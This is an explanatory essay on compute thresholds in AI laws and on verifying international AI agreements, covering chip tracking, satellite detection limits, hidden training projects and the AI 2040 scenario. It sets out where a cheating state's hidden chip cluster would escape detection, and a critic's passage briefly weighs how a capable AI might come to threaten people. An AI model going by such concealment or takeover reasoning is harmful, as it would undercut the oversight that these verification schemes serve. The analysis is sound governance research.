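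Existing laws are far milder than MIRI's draft treaty, and none of them bans training above the computing threshold it sets. They require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans or report serious incidents, and they apply to companies within a government's jurisdiction. They provide no way to verify what another state does in secret, but they show how legislators have handled a threshold they expected to become outdated.

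The EU made the computing threshold in its AI Act of 2024 easier to change than the rest of the law. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers granted by the legislators. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

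The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of models above it, so an efficient model that used little computing power can still fall under the stricter rules. This works somewhat like the general ban behind the chemical weapons lists, although the Commission must first learn that the model exists. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

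California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and has stricter duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing among other things that smaller models could prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

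New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a threshold of 10^26. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can issue regulations. But the threshold is in the statute, so changing it would probably require a new vote of the legislature.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Who can change the number | Time for others to object |
|---|---|---|---|
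| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | 3 months, or 6 if extended |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature, with yearly advice | Ordinary legislative process |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | State legislature | Ordinary legislative process |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 for the ban | Director-General, then the US and China | 30 days in an emergency |

Legislators also face pressure to raise these thresholds. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models, including some no longer near the frontier. A law meant for the few most advanced developers may then need a higher threshold, while one meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability needs a lower one. Letting officials update the threshold does not settle which aim the law should serve, and an official who can lower it on technical grounds can usually raise it too.

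### The case against quick changes

Developers need to know the rules before they spend money on a large training run, which takes months and uses chips ordered long before. If the limit were lowered during a run that was legal when it began, the developer might have to stop and lose most of what it had spent. California's law accounts for this by requiring the Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends new definitions, whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them.

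A regulator acting quickly could also act on a bad estimate. If an official accepted MIRI's figure of 60-fold a year and updated a limit of 10^24 FLOP after 27 months, the new limit would be about 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in little more than a day. If the true gain had been threefold a year, that limit would be more than 800 times stricter than intended, and ordinary university research would be illegal. The opposite mistake would leave the limit more than 800 times too loose. A slower procedure gives critics time to find such mistakes, but the limit keeps loosening in the meantime.

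Quick procedures also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues warn that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little public benefit, and give this as a reason for careful review. Their 30-day limit on emergency changes is a sensible safeguard against a Director-General who goes too far. It offers less protection to other countries if Washington and Beijing agree on a computing threshold that suits their own companies. Citizens of those countries could not vote out either member of the Council over a threshold they opposed, as they could their own legislators.

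Rules that are easy to tighten are often easy to abolish. In October 2023 President Biden, without waiting for Congress, issued an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and told the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

A treaty could avoid some of this by setting a schedule of falling limits, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. Developers could plan years ahead, and no official would need to choose a new number at short notice. Negotiators would still have to guess how fast efficiency will grow. If they planned for threefold gains a year and the true figure was sixfold, the effective limit would double every year even though everyone kept to the schedule.

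## Finding an undeclared AI project

Even when verification rules are out of date, other governments can find a hidden AI project if they look for something that every such project needs. Air samples exposed illegal CFC-11 this way, regardless of how factories made it. Training a model releases nothing as distinctive, but it requires chips, electricity, cooling and people, and most proposals for detecting secret AI work start from these.

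Nobody has tested the proposals against a real violator, because there is no AI treaty to violate. The evidence comes from engineering studies, public records of chips and data centres, and one long scenario about the 2030s.

### Checks on training, hardware and people

Some checks examine what a set of chips is doing. For example, when a developer declares a training run, inspectors can repeat part of it on computers they trust to see whether they get the same result. They can also compare the electricity the chips used with what the declared run should have needed. To do that, they must know how the training method normally behaves, so a new method can cause false alarms or missed violations until somebody updates the check.

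Checks on hardware depend much less on the training method. Factory records show how many chips exist, electricity records show where a large load runs day and night, and satellites photograph buildings and their cooling equipment. These checks still work if the training method changes, as long as the new method also needs thousands of specialised chips. A project that needed only a hundred would leave much less for them to detect.

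Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services can reveal a project whatever methods or chips it uses. An engineer can report a secret laboratory without knowing which limit it exceeds, much as an Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz without relying on Code 3.1. But a smaller project employs fewer people who might talk, and it could need even fewer if AI systems did much of the research.

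Current AI rules rely heavily on developers' own reports. A UN brief on verifying advanced AI (2025) argues that such reports do not replace outside oversight. It suggests audit trails that are hard to falsify, chips that can attest to what they have done, and legal protection for employees who confirm or contradict their employer's claims.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such checks could work together. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed and draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

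The proposal has six largely independent "layers" of verification. Inspectors would use them to confirm that declared computing was used as the developer claims, and that no undeclared computing took place, either in spare time at known data centres or at hidden ones. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how each layer works.

| Layer | What it does | After a change of training method | Can it reveal a hidden data centre? |
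|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Log what each chip runs | The analysis may need updating | Only indirectly |
| Network taps | Record the data that chips exchange | The analysis may need updating | Only indirectly |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Estimate how much computing took place | Expected readings may need updating | Only indirectly |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Little changes | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward |
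| Interviews with staff | Look for lies and inconsistencies | Little changes | Yes, if inspectors question the right people |
| National intelligence | Uses human sources and intercepted data | Little changes | Yes, if an agency has good sources |

Baker and colleagues write that any one of the verification layers, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. It is hard to see how chip features, taps or sensors could do this for hidden data centres, because nobody can attach a device to a chip without knowing where it is. These devices do help indirectly. If they account for everything the declared chips do, a cheat needs a separate stock of chips, which other checks can look for.

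The layers also differ in how ready they are. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but nobody knows how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. The technical layers could eventually give more exact answers, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get round them until engineers solve a long list of problems, including how to build sensors and chips that both sides trust.

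A state might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation. North Korea's refusal to open two buildings in 1993 worked somewhat like this. Inspectors never got in, but other governments learned a good deal from the refusal.

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment. Verifying rules on AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

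The two studies are compatible, since both forecast success only after a lot of work that nobody has yet done. Both concentrate on large installations, so neither conclusion carries over to a project small enough to fit in an ordinary building.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what happens to each kind of check as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks. (A GPU is the type of processor that most AI developers use.) Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They start from the principle that any stock of chips big enough to break an agreement must be under control.

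That leaves inspectors with three sub-problems:

- preventing monitored chips from doing forbidden work;
- making sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

For each measure, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing below which it stops working. For instance, if a satellite search finds every site with 50,000 chips but almost none with 500, its breaking point lies somewhere between. As algorithms improve, a treaty has to lower its limit to keep covering the same dangers, and the lower limit may fall below the breaking point.

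Koopmanschap and Barten expect checks on monitored chips to remain fairly effective. Inspectors know where these chips are and can watch them individually, and as a last resort the operator can cut the power to the building. Lower limits mean more sites to inspect and higher costs, but the method still works.

New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production. A much lower limit might one day make a secret chip factory useful, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

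As secret sites get smaller, finding undeclared chips is the first part of verification to fail. A smaller site uses less electricity, employs fewer people and leaves fewer permits and sales records, and there are many more ordinary buildings of about the same size. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began. Any stock they missed then could stay hidden for as long as the chips lasted.

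Existing proposals pay less attention to finding undeclared AI projects than to other parts of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into 15 types for controlling monitored chips, 11 for tracking new ones and eight for finding hidden ones. Two of the proposals contain no measures for finding hidden chips. Six include challenge inspections, a power that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not use in its first 25 years.

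### 15.7 million chips with known owners

Existing records account for most of the world's advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

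The 78 per cent figure does not measure inspectors' chance of finding a hidden project. A company can own a chip without anyone outside knowing where it is, and Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large data centres. A cheating state would also try to use the chips that are hardest to trace, so the missing share matters more than the average. The count relies on public information, which intelligence agencies can already supplement and which would improve if a treaty required owners to declare their chips.

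Smuggling makes the initial count of chips harder. Epoch AI reports that indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Most of these chips probably run ordinary commercial services, and their owners are hiding them from American customs officers rather than treaty inspectors. But if China joined an agreement, its first declaration would have to include hardware that Chinese companies had bought illegally, and those companies might not want to admit having it.

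### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks increasingly like what many ordinary buildings have.

The figure is based mainly on one open-source project by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to set the boundary precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a better search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already be able to.

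The test also used data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as highly uncertain.

Searching for smaller sites also produces more false leads. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites, inspectors would have to investigate between three and 13 false alarms among the larger data centres, and between 100 and 300 among all those above 0.1 megawatts. If the check had to cover every commercial building with a similar electricity bill, there would be tens of thousands of false alarms. Requesting a challenge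 inspection is a serious accusation, and no government could make thousands of them.

Whether a breaking point of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on the treaty's training limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 FLOP, in the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows roughly how long H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take to reach each limit.

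| Ban on training above | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 83 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be fairly easy to police with satellites, because a site too small for them to find could not realistically reach it. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to police, since a site with a tenth as many chips as the smallest one satellites can reliably find would pass it in a month. However, dozens of models already exceed that limit, so a small breach would not by itself produce anything new or especially dangerous.

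Efficiency gains gradually make undeclared projects harder to find, because the same work needs fewer chips. If efficiency triples each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in about two years, and satellites would then probably miss it. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, this would take about 15 months. Lowering the treaty's limit does not help, because inspectors still have to find the smaller site.

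### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

Even if inspectors missed a project, it might be too small to matter. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, relies on this argument. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its recommended plan, "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the scenario, describe the agreement as a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed.

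The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them all to data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. The monitoring equipment for these sites would take a year or two to develop. Alexander reports that the authors expect the governments to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a hidden project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

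The scenario's hidden project is smaller than that remainder suggests. It has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the 200 million are used for AI research and development, so the hidden project has about 0.5 per cent as much computing as the open projects use for that purpose. The authors expect the hidden project to advance slowly because they consider computing a key driver of progress.

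By the standards of current laws, 500,000 H100s are still a lot, since they would reach the 10^26 operations at which California's law begins to apply in about six days. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already brought more than 500,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, although many of those will have worn out by 2029.

The AI Futures Project also estimated how much AI computing China could divert if it began preparing a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the plan competently. Its 80 per cent confidence interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's total, and its median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for later discovery. The undeclared project in the scenario therefore has only a third of the median amount.

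A rough calculation shows how far the conclusion depends on algorithms. To do work that at first required 200 times as much computing, the hidden project needs a 200-fold gain in efficiency. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, that takes:

years needed = ln(200) / ln(g)

The project would take about five years if algorithms improve threefold each year, about three years if they improve sixfold, and 13 years if they improve only 1.5-fold. The formula is much cruder than the scenario's own model because it ignores staff, worn-out chips and the experiments that new algorithms require. Still, it shows that a delay of more than a decade requires slow progress in algorithms. The number of hidden chips matters less, because with threefold gains, tripling the stock shortens the project by only one year.

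Plan A restricts research on algorithms far more than the growth of monitored computing, because an efficient method, unlike a million chips, can leak to a secret laboratory in a conversation. MIRI would restrict research for a similar reason, but it would also limit the computing that anyone may use.

### Would a hidden project matter?

Some critics think the plan does too little to prevent a breakthrough that needs far less computing than leading models use. One cites an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100. On that estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would match more than a million brains, if anyone knew how to use them as well as a brain uses its neurons. The scenario's defenders reply that sudden breakthroughs of this kind have been rare, and that the agreement gives nobody an obvious new reason to find one.

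The brain is evidence that efficient intelligence is physically possible, but it is weak evidence about whether a small, isolated group could discover the method within ten years. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. The defenders' argument from past advances is more useful for planning, but it draws on a short history in which almost nobody had to work with few chips.

Other readers think that the scenario exaggerates the danger. One argues that governments willing to accept such a drastic agreement would be too afraid of advanced AI to build it secretly. He thinks there is a more than 70 per cent chance that spies would find a hidden project, and he expects other countries would then bomb it. He adds that the project would need replacement chips, because AI chips mostly fail after about five years. He also argues that even a very capable AI would have to build factories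 or weapons that others could see before it threatened anyone.

His point about fear is the weakest of these. As another participant replied, each government could fear AI and still want a slightly better system than its rival's. A shared fear might persuade both to set a lower limit, but they would still be tempted to exceed it. Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme despite having signed the NPT. The points about worn-out chips and visible factories are stronger because they apply whatever the government intends. Even so, chips that lasted five years would leave enough time for a project that copied efficient methods from elsewhere.

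The same critic thinks Plan A makes a hidden project more dangerous than it needs to be. Because the plan lets monitored computing and robot industries grow very large, a state with a slightly better secret AI could try to seize some of them. He would prefer governments to dismantle part of the chip supply. That would leave a cheating state with less to seize, but it would also sacrifice most of the economic benefits that Plan A promises.

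In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the plan's politics, arguing that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. He also quotes estimates by the plan's authors, who give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

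The importance of detection depends partly on how long the agreement is likely to last. If a hidden project needs more than a decade and the agreement has nearly an even chance of failing before then, the cheat's main reward may be a head start when the agreement ends. A modest secret stock of chips and a trained staff would help with that, even if the project never overtook anyone while the agreement lasted.

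The authors are more confident about later years. By 2040, they expect to be sure that no hidden project exists, thanks to lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring. Baker and colleagues also mention better lie detection as a possibility, but warn that governments could abuse it. No reliable lie detector exists yet, so a plan that needs one to rule out secret projects depends on a future invention.

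### How inspections expose secrets

More intrusive inspections would find more, but they would also reveal more about the country that admits them. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, argues that this problem could get worse as monitoring improves. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above some amount of computing. This would warn each country of what the other is doing without requiring either to stop. Such an agreement is weaker than a cap but perhaps easier to reach.

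To check that a declared run stayed within its stated size, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From that they could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. They might also see a laboratory's most valuable commercial methods.

Daley draws on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. States can monitor a weapon easily if outsiders can tell it apart from civilian technology and it sits in separate facilities. Missile silos meet both conditions. A fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, meets neither, which is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system. Large AI clusters fall in between. They are easy to recognise as installations, but the same chips may serve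 a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should confirm compliance without passing on anything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected and kept. For example, some chips could use cryptography to prove how much computing they did without disclosing what they computed. Daley admits nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

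Better analysis makes it harder to filter the data inspectors receive so that it doesn't reveal other secrets. Software that can detect a forbidden training run from power use and chip records can also infer a laboratory's schedule from them, and governments can store the data and analyse it again later with better tools. The inspected state will therefore want to release less data. That leaves more uncertainty, which opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state can use to demand further access.

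This is a convincing account of why governments might refuse to open their data centres, but it applies less to the search for undeclared ones. Satellite images, factory records and defectors' accounts can help find them with little or no access to a rival's working computers. Daley himself treats a secret cluster as a detection problem. He separates it from the problem of accounting for a training run spread over several companies, and from the effect of better algorithms, which can let a compliant run produce an unexpectedly capable model. Concerns about secrecy matter again once somebody suspects a particular building and asks to inspect it.

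### Politics and the number of inspections

In 1963, Moscow and Washington disagreed over how many inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three and the Americans asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The numbers reflected each government's political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept.

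In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that missing technology sometimes limited the verification of nuclear weapons, but the main obstacles were political, both within countries and between governments. They expect AI to be similar and want technical advisers to prepare now, even though an agreement seems unlikely.

People who write about AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspectors check that a state's civilian nuclear industry stays civilian. Arms control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons or tests, sometimes through very intrusive visits and sometimes entirely from a distance. An AI agreement between the United States and China might need both, with an agency auditing companies' data centres and each government using its own intelligence to look for hidden ones.

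Iran's record supports Panda and McKeon's claim. The IAEA knows how to measure enriched uranium, but it cannot measure Iran's because Iran will not let it in. The claim is less convincing for small AI sites. Political goodwill between the United States and China would make both governments readier to share records and allow visits, but it would not make a building with a thousand chips look different from its neighbours. Koopmanschap and Barten leave political and legal obstacles out of their analysis, but say that these may cause trouble before the technical limits do.

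Panda and McKeon also advise against planning only for the worst case. A government that insists on certainty will never sign anything, because some hidden capacity is always conceivable. The more practical standard is whether it would discover a project early enough to respond. By that standard, a verification system that missed a thousand chips but reliably found a hundred thousand could be good enough for several years, depending on how quickly efficiency improved.

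### A joint American and Chinese proposal

Researchers from the US and China have begun to look for checks that both governments might accept. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They start from past cooperation and ask how to turn a general aim into a concrete claim that someone can check. The Shenzhen promise to keep humans involved in military decisions has not yet been turned into such a claim.

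Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that governments and companies still need to test them. Like most of the six layers, these approaches suit a party that has made a claim and is willing to let others confirm it. They would probably be easier to agree on than a search for secret sites, and each declared chip they accounted for would be one fewer available to a hidden project.

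They also recommend research on verification that both countries can trust. Neither side would accept a sensor or a sealed chip designed by the other alone. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty with nuclear tests and held two Joint Verification Experiments, the first at the Nevada Test Site. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between AI verification experts, which could begin before any treaty exists.
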